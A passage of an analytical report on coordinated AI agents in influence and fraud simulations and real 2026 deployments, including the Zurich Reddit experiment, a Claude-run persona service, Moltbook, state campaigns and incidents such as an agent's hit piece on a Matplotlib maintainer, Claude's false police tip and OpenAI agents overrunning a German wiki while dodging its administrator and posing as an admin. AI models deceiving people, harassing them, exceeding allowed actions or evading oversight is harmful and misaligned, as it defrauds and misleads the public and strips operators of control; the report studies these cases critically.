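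The result holds best for who interacted with whom, where the known-teammates condition came out slightly ahead of planning. It is weaker elsewhere, where knowing teammates produced about 40% of the gain from planning in use of the hashtag and overlap of re-shares, and about 60% in re-shares by ordinary users.

Orlando and colleagues describe the known-teammates condition as adding only information, but its prompt also contained an order to actively coordinate with the accounts on the list and the statement "Coordination is not optional". The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of a list of teammates and an order to support them. A fourth condition, with the names but no order, would have shown the effect of the names alone.

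A shared goal alone produced much of the coordination. If a campaign agent had re-shared posts from the other 49 accounts at random, about 18% of its re-shares would have gone to the other nine campaign agents. The actual figure was 83%, even though the agents didn't know who their teammates were. They probably found one another through the hashtag and the candidate's name.

Planning also made the campaign agents sound more alike. Their posts scored 0.91 for similarity, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users' posts, and they kept recommending shared key phrases as a strategy. A platform that compared the accounts would have an obvious pattern to look for. The similarity also means the agents did poorly on one part of Schroeder and colleagues' definition, the ability to vary tone and content while pursuing a shared aim. Ballon writes that small differences between posts make such conversations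 seem genuine, which may be true for somebody who sees only two or three posts.

The hashtag figures cover all posts, including the campaign agents' own, so part of the increase may come from repetition within the campaign. They are also identical, down to the standard deviations, to those in the 2025 version, which had only three runs of each condition. The published paper attributes them to ten runs, so they may not have been updated.

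Orlando and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 agents, 100 of them running the campaign. To keep the computing manageable, they gave each agent a 4% chance of acting in each of 300 rounds, or about 12 turns. With so few turns, the campaign agents formed just 2.8% of their possible links when they had only the goal. This rose to 4.4% when they knew their teammates and 4.8% when they also planned together, so teammates' names and the order to coordinate again produced most of the gain. The similarity of their posts rose from 0.86 with only the goal to 0.91 with known teammates and 0.90 with planning. The pattern held with ten times as many agents, although the paper appears to report a single run of each condition.

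Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. This weakness is unlikely to hold operators back for long, because anyone can already download models much stronger than the one that worked.

Nobody approved the agents' individual posts, and only in that sense did they coordinate "Without Human Direction", as the headline of Ballon's article puts it. People chose the candidate, the hashtag and the team members, ordered the agents to cooperate, and scheduled the planning sessions. Ballon's description of a real attack also begins with a person who sets a goal and designates the agents as a team. The researchers controlled the whole network and could have stopped the campaign at any time.

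### Fraud by cooperating agents

Private coordination made a much bigger difference in a simulation of financial fraud. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, placed ten fraud agents among 100 agents playing ordinary users. The fraud agents started with posts covering 28 types of scam, such as fake investments, jobs and charities. They could post and comment publicly, win a user's trust in private messages and then ask for money. Their instructions were to get as many users as possible to transfer money, and they could decide how to do it and whether to work together.

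The study used two outcome measures:

$$R_{\text{conv}} = \frac{\text{private conversations that ended in fraud}}{\text{all private conversations between fraud agents and users}}$$

$$R_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\text{users defrauded}}{\text{all users}}$$

An agent can succeed in most of its private conversations and still defraud a small share of users. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 76.5% of its private conversations but defrauded only 17% of users. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 60.2% of conversations but defrauded 41% of users, because it reached more of them. Its agents wrote 1,548 public comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's, and each new comment made the recommendation system treat an old scam post as fresh. Posting a lot was not enough by itself, since Qwen-2.5-72B published more posts than DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded only 2% of users.

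Ren and colleagues measured the effect of collusion by running DeepSeek-R1 with and without private channels where the fraud agents could share information and plan.

| | Conversations ending in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| Without collusion | 35.0% | 17% |
| With collusion | 60.2% | 41% |

Collusion more than doubled the number of victims. The difference between the tasks may explain why private planning added fairly little in the USC experiment once the agents knew their teammates. Anyone can help a hashtag by re-sharing a post they see, but fraud takes sustained work on one person, so it helps if one agent can tell another whom to approach and what that person has already heard. At least two DeepSeek-R1 agents privately contacted the same user in 41% of cases, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model that defrauded far fewer people.

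The researchers then tried three countermeasures against fraud agents running on DeepSeek-V3.

| Countermeasure | Users defrauded | Conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on scam posts and in private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| An AI monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users share warnings about fraud | 2% | 12.5% |

Warnings did the least, slightly reducing the number of victims while the success rate in private conversations rose. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents adapted to the warnings. But the change is small, and the paper gives DeepSeek-V3's normal rate of users defrauded as 11%, 12% or 15% in different comparisons, so the effect may be mostly noise. The falls to 3% and 2% are much less likely to be noise. Sharing warnings worked nearly as well when only half the users took part.

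Using only public activity, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the fraud agents and never flagged an honest one. That would be excellent on a real platform, but avoiding false flags is easier with 100 honest accounts than with millions. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts would still have a 37% chance of flagging none out of 100. On a platform with a million honest users, it would ban 10,000. Banned fraudsters in the simulation also couldn't come back with new accounts.

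### Simulated users and real people

The fraud study's results depended heavily on which model simulated the ordinary users. Ren and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster and changed only the users' model. The share of users who lost money was 11% with Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% with the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1% with DeepSeek-V3. None of these figures can be read as the share of people who would fall for the same scam.

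In the USC experiment, the same model wrote the propaganda and simulated the people who read it. A model may well be unusually receptive to its own style of writing, or respond to political prompts more uniformly than people do. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model could bias the results and suggest repeating the experiment with other models.

The simulated platforms were also easy places to run a campaign. Unlike X, USC's had no moderation or suspensions. If it had removed 5% of the remaining campaign agents each round, on average fewer than one of the ten would have been left after 50 rounds. The campaign also controlled a fifth of all accounts, far more than would be likely on a real platform. The fraud study tested smaller shares by keeping the number of fraud agents at ten and adding users. The agents defrauded 12% of 100 users, 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500.

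Orlando and colleagues accept most of this. They write that their results compare ways of coordinating and are not direct estimates of real-world impact. This is a fair defence of the main finding, since all three conditions had the same simulated users and no moderation, but it does little to support claims about elections. The experiment supports the statement by Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, to Ballon that automated coordination is "already technically possible", but it did not measure the "opinion manipulation and belief change" he also warned of.

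No people took part in these simulations, so they couldn't measure changes in people's beliefs. The nearest measure was whether ordinary agents used the hashtag, and the 2025 version of the USC paper points out that using it doesn't necessarily mean endorsing the campaign. People often repeat a political hashtag to mock it. Agents that already leaned towards the campaign adopted the hashtag quickly, while opponents needed to see it many more times first.

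Wide circulation can also have little effect on real people. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They also cite laboratory evidence that language models can shift deeply held beliefs, but that evidence concerns how AI-written text affects a reader, and a crowd of accounts might have a larger or smaller effect. Jonas Kunst, who worked on the paper, said "We're not predicting outcomes" in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), but argued that coordinated AI clearly makes influence cheaper.

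### How inauthentic accounts influence a community

Researchers at Indiana University avoided language models altogether and gave their simulated users simple rules. In Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, each account on a network of people and bots sometimes posts something new and otherwise reposts an item from its feed. The chance that it picks item $i$ is

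$$P(i) = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

where $f_i$ is how appealing the item seems and the sum covers everything in the feed. When a person creates an item, its appeal matches its quality. Items from bots have no quality but can be just as appealing, or more so.

The researchers varied how many people followed the bots, how appealing the bots' posts were and whether the bots targeted influential users. The number of followers mattered most, and the average quality of what people shared fell abruptly once they followed about 1% of the bots. Above that level, making the posts more appealing had little effect. Targeting influential users added little harm below 1% and reduced the harm above it, because the bots filled a few popular accounts' feeds with junk and left many other people's feeds relatively clean.

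Bots in the model post only worthless items by assumption, so more contact with them was bound to lower the average. The sudden drop and the result for influential users are more informative.

Lou and colleagues compared the model with real Twitter data and found that it reproduced one pattern, in which articles from unreliable sources and from fact-checkers were about equally popular. With other settings, the model could also make falsehoods more popular than the truth, so each match is weaker evidence that the model is accurate. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a later version of the simulation on the structure of a real network.

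Menczer, who worked on both versions, wrote in Salon that infiltrating a community was by far the most effective tactic the researchers had simulated. Menczer expects AI agents to be good at it because they can win followers by talking to sports fans about the latest game and to news readers about current events. The 2019 model doesn't test whether agents can win followers this way, since the researchers set the number of followers themselves.

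It gives a rough idea of how many followers a campaign would need. If people follow 1% of the bots on average, the average bot has 1% of the community as followers, or 100 people in a community of 10,000. The fox8 accounts averaged about 60 followers from outside the botnet, spread across all of Twitter.

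## How much humans still direct deployed agents

Researchers running a simulation know exactly what they told each agent, but outsiders studying a real platform mostly see only the posts and have to work out who was behind them. For six deployments, enough information has become public to establish, at least in part, who set the goal, who approved each act, and who could see the agents and stop them.

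### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of nearly four million people, using accounts that posed as ordinary users. Members of the community post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and give a mark called a delta to a reply that changes their mind. The moderators found out about the comments only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards, and told the members in April 2025.

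The researchers, who asked to stay anonymous, described their pipeline in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software collected new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the model received only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. The software produced several candidate replies, and a model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

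The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. The accounts posted about 15 comments a day, few enough for someone to read carefully. Yet the approved comments included some in which accounts claimed to be a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, so the reviewers evidently didn't consider an invented life story harmful. Approving every action is the closest control a person can have over a bot, but it only prevents actions that the approver objects to.

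According to the draft, 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, so the profiling made almost no difference. The rate was 9% for comments from the specially trained model and about 3% for human commenters. The comparison with humans probably overstates the AI's advantage, because many ordinary commenters aren't trying very hard to persuade anyone, whereas the software chose the best of several attempts at each reply and could invent whatever experience suited the argument. A delta also shows only that someone publicly conceded a point, which may not be a lasting change of mind.

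The moderators complained to the university. Their rules ban undisclosed AI comments, and none of the members had agreed to take part. The researchers had also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. They had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the university's ethics committee, whose advice was not binding.

The researchers replied that the danger of AI persuasion justified breaking the rules, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on arguments from the same community without posting anything there. That kind of test can't show whether someone who holds a view will give it up, so the live experiment was still useful, but it would have been nearly as useful without the fake trauma.

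The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

The researchers directed this deployment closely. They set the goal, approved each comment and could stop at any time. Reddit could also stop the accounts, and it said it had detected many of them, but the people arguing with the accounts did not know they were bots.

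### A paid influence service that ran on Claude

In April 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*, about a commercial service it had banned. The service ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for at least four clients with different political interests. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, and others supported Kenyan politicians. Anthropic did not identify the clients. It thought the campaigns resembled state operations but could not confirm a link.

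Each account had a written persona with a political alignment and a record of its past actions. For a given post, Claude judged whether the persona should like, comment on, share or ignore it, and wrote any comment. It also wrote prompts for image generators. The operators told it to have personas respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots.

This goes further than fox8, in which a script seems to have chosen the actions while ChatGPT supplied the words. Here Claude chose the actions too, but only from a short menu. Someone else had designed the character it acted for and signed up the client it served, and Claude didn't decide which country's politics to interfere in.

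Anthropic did not describe anyone approving each action, and it seems unlikely that anyone did, since the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That engagement includes likes, so far fewer people may have had a conversation with a persona. None of the posts went viral. The service appears to have favored accounts that lasted over accounts that got attention, which makes sense for a business that charges for continued influence.

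Because the service used a hosted model, Anthropic could read the requests and close the accounts, which stopped the service from using Claude. But the personas were text files, so the operators could have continued with another company's model or one of their own.

### Moltbook's agents and their owners

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook at the end of January 2026 as a place where agents post and people only watch. It drew more than 37,000 agents in its first few days and 1.5 million within a week, according to WBUR's *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t*, an opinion essay by the science writer Joelle Renstrom.

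The 1.5 million figure came from Moltbook's counter. In February the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone who knew where to look, and that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site had no effective limit on registrations, and Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said that a single agent had registered 500,000 accounts. So the counter measured registrations, many of which probably had no working agent behind them.

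Schlicht said in a February interview that agents decide for themselves whether to post, comment or like, and guessed that they act without their human 99% of the time. Renstrom argues nearly the opposite on WBUR, saying that owners direct their bots to post about particular subjects, other bots join in, and people "pull the strings" while pretending not to.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. An OpenClaw agent that checks the site every half hour does so 96 times in two days. If its owner tells it what to post on one of those occasions, the agent has still acted alone on about 99% of them. But the post the owner asked for may be the one that spreads widely. Schlicht's figure could therefore be right about routine activity even if owners directed many of the posts that made Moltbook famous.

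Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. An agent that runs on a timer posts at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who steps in breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between an agent's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Gaps of 30, 30, 60 and 30 minutes give a value of about 0.35. Gaps of 2, 5, 300 and 13 minutes, which look more like a person who sits down, types for a while and goes away, give about 1.6.

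Among the accounts Li could classify, more looked human-influenced than autonomous. Six stories from the site spread widely, including ones about agents founding a religion or declaring hostility to humanity, but Li could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, posting seconds apart, which suggests a bot farm.

One weakness of this method is that an agent that posts only when it finds something interesting will have irregular gaps even if nobody prompts it. Timing can suggest when a person intervened, but it can't show whose idea a post was. If an owner writes "start a religion" in the agent's instructions and then leaves it alone, the agent will post at regular intervals even though the religion was the owner's idea.

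Li's second test is more convincing because it doesn't rely only on when agents post. After the database leak, Moltbook closed for almost two days and reset the agents' access keys, so agents needed new keys to return. Most of the first to return were agents whose post timing had already looked human-influenced, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention.

WBUR reports that some users also got around the bots-only rule by posting or upvoting directly, without an agent. Until Moltbook fixed the leak, anyone who found it could take an agent's key and post under its name. Readers therefore can't tell whether an alarming post from that week came from an agent, its owner or a stranger.

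Many agents' goals clearly came from their owners. In *There's a new 'Reddit for AIs', with no humans allowed*, Baxter quotes an agent called Fred_OC, about 15 minutes old, which said its mandate was to generate revenue for an owner who worked in weather derivatives. Other agents may have picked up goals from strangers. On 3 February, several posted manifestos urging others to break free of their humans, and an agent that tracked spam wrote that three of them sounded like the same prompt injection. That is only one agent's opinion, but prompt injection is a more ordinary explanation than a revolt.

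WBUR's headline still goes too far. OpenClaw's timer lets an agent read a thread and answer it while its owner is asleep, and nobody chooses the reply or sees it before it is posted. On the second question, routine Moltbook posts are about as free of human direction as any on record. The answer to the third question is mixed. An owner can switch an agent off, but an owner with 88 agents is unlikely to be reading what they write. Moltbook can stop all the agents on its site, as the key reset showed. But Baxter reports that Schlicht had handed the moderator's job to an agent, Clawd Clawderberg, so some of the monitoring was also automated.

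### The Iranian campaign

On 18 September 2026, the New York Times reported on influence campaigns in which AI agents using Chinese open-weight models opened and ran fake accounts. According to Anews, a Turkish news site that summarised the report, officials and researchers considered the campaigns relatively crude but were struck that agents had handled nearly the whole process.

Three weeks earlier, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described what is almost certainly the same Iranian operation. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as Americans in cities such as Washington and San Diego, ran meme pages, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised Republicans. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, which fits the Times' figure of nearly 80,000.

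The campaign's Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,500 followers each, compared with 74 for fox8's accounts. Meta told Axios that the campaign's reach was "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited" (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). The accounts also messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, but none accepted.

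Meta's description differs from the Times' on the role of agents. Meta wrote that "network operators" managed the personas and produced the content, only some of which was AI-generated, and it did not mention agents in this case. Elsewhere in the report, Meta said it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents "extensively at scale", and that human and organisational bottlenecks still limited full automation.

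The numbers are also hard to reconcile, since a network of 35 accounts is too small for hundreds of agents to have had one each. Most of the agents may have worked on X or TikTok, or the agent count may cover several campaigns.

Neither side had a complete view. Meta could see the accounts and the connections they came from, but not the software on the operators' machines, and a person and an agent can look much the same in that data. The US officials may have had intelligence from inside the operation, but they spoke anonymously and have published none of it. Both descriptions could be true if a small staff used agents for much of the routine work, though that is a guess.

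The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta as saying that AI is now part of systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but omits the words that follow, "per unit of output". The omission makes the case for autonomy look stronger than it is. A team of 20 people publishing 100,000 posts a month would put very little work into each post but would still be running the campaign.

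### IntelEye's bought accounts

IntelEye has said more about its operation than any government has about its own. Former employees of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, founded it in Tel Aviv in 2023. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek, though only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts about Israel's coming election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against. Sellek said the agents were not very successful.

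So people obtained the accounts in this campaign, and the agents did not have to get past a sign-up page. Such accounts are plentiful. Meta found about 575,000, mostly dormant, that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they had aged.

Sellek also said that the model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. No other operator has stated so clearly that nobody approved the posts. The company has an interest in holding the model responsible for the posts, but the claim is plausible because reading the output of 1,000 accounts would have taken a sizeable staff.

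IntelEye says that it does not run influence campaigns and that this was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides of the election is consistent with that explanation, but also with an attempt to build up accounts by stirring arguments. A test of whether platforms could detect agents would normally involve telling the platforms at some point, and Sellek conceded that the company should have done so. Without published results or a research plan from before the accounts were discovered, there is little reason to accept the company's claim.

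Even if the claim is true, IntelEye did much the same thing as the Zurich researchers, but on a larger scale and apparently without reviewing each comment as they did. People discussing an election had no more chance to refuse than the members of r/changemyview.

A Meta spokesperson called the activity an apparent attempt to coordinate fake accounts across several platforms and said that Meta's automated systems had removed most of the accounts. Ynet links IntelEye to an unnamed Israeli business that, according to Meta's report, ran 1,044 Instagram accounts and used an AI company's API to produce comments in bulk. That business may have run a different operation, since its targets in Meta's report include France, Britain, Iran and several African countries, but not Israel. Meta also judged that it worked for several paying clients.

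### China's staffed operations

Published accounts of the Times' investigation give almost no detail about the Chinese campaign. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, adds only that US officials said China had tested the same methods.

OpenAI has published much more about other Chinese operations, which involve people throughout. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had the model polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The status reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics, and DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operation's own machines.

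In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The people who set its goal had gone ahead without the hosted model's help.

The campaign achieved very little. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, and none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. The figures for staff and accounts may be inflated, since they come from status reports, and people may write those to impress a superior.

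OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two more groups. Their members asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments, which fake accounts then posted on X. One group also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. The division of labour was much the same as in fox8. Most of the posts got little or no response.

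However, OpenAI can see only how people use its own models. An operator who wanted hundreds of agents to deceive people for months would have good reason to use a downloaded model instead, because OpenAI couldn't see that activity. OpenAI's reports are therefore good evidence that heavily staffed operations are common, but only weak evidence that autonomous ones are rare.

In *More sophistication, less slop*, the US contractor Two Six Technologies tracked covert Russian and Chinese activity on X from 2024 to 2026. The number of fake accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, while the number of posts fell by half. The company concludes that these groups are reusing old accounts and not widely using agents to open new ones. Agents could still be running the old accounts, but output would be unlikely to fall during a large move to automation.

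### Whether autonomous swarms already exist

The Times' report is mostly compatible with the findings of Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, who found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale, although the two seem to conflict at first.

"Fully autonomous" is a demanding standard. Even by the officials' account, people in Iran chose the American public as the target, and somebody modified the models and started the agents. A claim of autonomy "at scale" also depends on the number of accounts. Meta's Iranian network had 35, and IntelEye had about 1,000 that worked. The investigation may be right, but it isn't clear evidence because it relies largely on unnamed officials.

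The paper and the officials differ on timing. The paper predicts that operations combining people and AI will come before autonomous swarms, and it cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. The officials describe agents that already open accounts, write posts and coordinate with each other. If the officials are right, the Iranian campaign reached at least the second level of the paper's four-level ladder, and the third if the agents also changed their messages in response to engagement. No public evidence shows whether they did.

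The evidence suggests that agents have taken over the writing and many of the individual decisions in some real campaigns, but people still choose the aims and usually supply the accounts, money or infrastructure.

| Deployment | Who set the goal? | Who approved each act? | Who could see the agents and stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | The researchers | The researchers, by their own account | The researchers; Reddit, where it detected the accounts |
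| Influence service on Claude | The operators and their clients | Probably nobody; Claude chose from a short list of actions | The operators; Anthropic, which banned them; the platforms |
| Moltbook | Owners, along with Moltbook's instruction file and sometimes strangers | Nobody for routine posts; owners for an unknown share of the rest | Owners, if they were watching; Moltbook |
| Iranian campaign | A state-backed group | Disputed: officials describe agents at work, Meta describes human operators | The operators; the platforms, but not the model's developer |
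| IntelEye | The company | Nobody, according to its co-founder | The company; the platforms, which it had not told |
| Chinese campaign | A state-backed group | Not public | The operators; the platforms, if they detected it |

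## Actions that nobody asked for

The agents in the influence campaigns did roughly what their operators wanted. In other cases from 2026, an operator gave an agent an ordinary task, and the agent then did something in public that the operator had not requested or approved. The agent's goal still came from the operator, but as far as anyone can tell, the operator did not want the public act.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

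Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, which means he helps decide which changes the project accepts. Matplotlib is a free tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python, downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make part of Matplotlib slightly faster. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a request labelled "Good first issue". The project reserves such tasks for people who are learning, and requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. Shambaugh closed the proposal.

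The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had looked up his past contributions and personal information, made up some details, and blamed the rejection on prejudice and fear of being replaced. It later apologised but left the post online.

Shambaugh saw the attack straight away and already knew that an agent had written it. He quickly published his own account, which probably limited the damage. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in places that linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article with quotes from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and had to withdraw the article. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth including, regardless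 of who had written it.

The operator eventually came forward in an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh reproduces. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work, but denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent was acting at L4 when it brought matters to its user, and the user kept pushing it to L5. After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

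The operator had asked for blog posts and replies to critics, but not for an attack on a named person. The agent's character file made such an attack more likely. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down or let anyone intimidate it. Its only prohibitions were against being an "asshole" and leaking private information. The file contained no order to harass anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines were added, and the agent may have written them itself, since OpenClaw agents can edit their own character files.

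Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The best evidence for the agent acting on its own is that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that the attack came eight hours into that period. This suggests that software was running the account but, like the timing of posts on Moltbook, can't rule out a one-line order from the owner. Nobody has verified the operator's statement. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, but they are still one person's guess, though a careful one.

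Shambaugh argues that whether the operator directed the harassment matters less than people think, because harassment is now easy and hard to trace in either case. That is true for future victims, but the distinction matters a good deal more for judging whether the operator was malicious or careless.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites. Anthropic had both developed Claude and operated it in these cases.

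In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was visiting randomly selected web pages, making up an example task for each and carrying it out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which had a form for tips. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message it sent, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and falsely described seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The model presumably chose this task because people use such pages to submit tips.

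Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Most people would consider a false murder tip destructive even without a rule about forms, so the missing rule explains only part of what happened.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police found no sign of a breach but called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The tip did no known harm, though not because of anything Anthropic did. Officials did not explain why the filter caught it, and a more detailed tip might have wasted detectives' time.

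Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* adds that, by Anthropic's account, the model sometimes expected another confirmation page. It also cites a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents had sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, which the department did not process. This may be the same incident Anthropic disclosed.

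Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task and should stop. That explanation doesn't fit the police tip, because nothing prevented Claude from finishing that task. It also doesn't fit a model that misjudges which button is the last one. Training a model to give up more readily would help with persistence but would do little about the other two mistakes.

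Anthropic ended the test that produced the tip, moved some other tests offline and kept internet access off for all its internal evaluations. UA.News reports that Anthropic's new monitoring tools blocked all the unwanted actions when the company ran the cases again. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since Anthropic already knew which actions the tools had to catch.

### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, thousands of agents passed notes to one another on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for software developers that anyone can edit. The site had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

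On the website Collusion Wiki, four independent researchers report finding about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) places all of these on DSEwiki, but about 1,000 seem to have been on other wikis.

The agents' task was to look up facts on the web under time limits, usually in five rounds. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes to answer the first question, waited about 43 minutes, and then had 65 seconds to answer the next. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent could do much better if another one told it the questions in advance. The agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it. But on 24 May they began posting lists of useful links on DSEwiki. On 16 June they started to address one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the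 next week.

These agents coordinated through a shared memory, but without the help that the campaign agents had in the Southern California experiment. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody had given them a list of teammates or told them to cooperate. Each agent was only trying to finish its own task, so they were a looser group than the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

The site's administrator thought the pages were spam and started deleting them. Gulf News' *Researchers say thousands of AI agents turned an obscure German wiki* reports that the administrator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. One agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Nine times, the agents replaced the front page with their own links and the administrator restored it. According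 to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, agents also posed as an administrator under an almost identical username.

New edits nearly stopped on 22 June, but the cleanup took about five more weeks. This unpaid work was the main known harm. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered some of the agents' tampering with the site to be an attempted hack, but OpenAI disputes that description.

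Two outsiders found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story by Seetharaman and Satter that made the case public on 4 September. The stronger evidence of a link to OpenAI is that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and that visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the pages on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped. About half the accounts also had names that referred to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anybody can choose such a name.

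OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. It called the episode misalignment, meaning that an AI system had acted in ways people did not intend, and promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the company did not say what it had known or when. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story, but the site's logs suggest that some staff were looking at the pages in June. Both could be right if the people who stopped the agents did not tell senior managers, though that is speculation.

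The wiki may not have been the only such site. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consist of only a few posts, and many lack independent confirmation.

### How long it took to notice

| Case | Who noticed first | Time until the operator noticed | Time until those affected could learn who was responsible |
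|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | Shambaugh | Not known, but the agent reported the criticism to its operator | The operator is still anonymous |
| Police tip | Anthropic | 72 days | 81 days |
| German wiki | The administrator, who took it for spam | About 28 days, judging by the visits | 103 days |

In all three cases the operator could have stopped the agents at any time but wasn't paying enough attention. The wiki agents nearly stopped within a day of the first visits from OpenAI's addresses, and Anthropic shut down its test once it found the tip. A rule requiring companies to report incidents immediately would have shortened the police department's wait by nine days at most. Anthropic could have avoided the other 72 days only by checking sooner what its test was sending to strangers' websites.

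### Whether the agents were "rogue"

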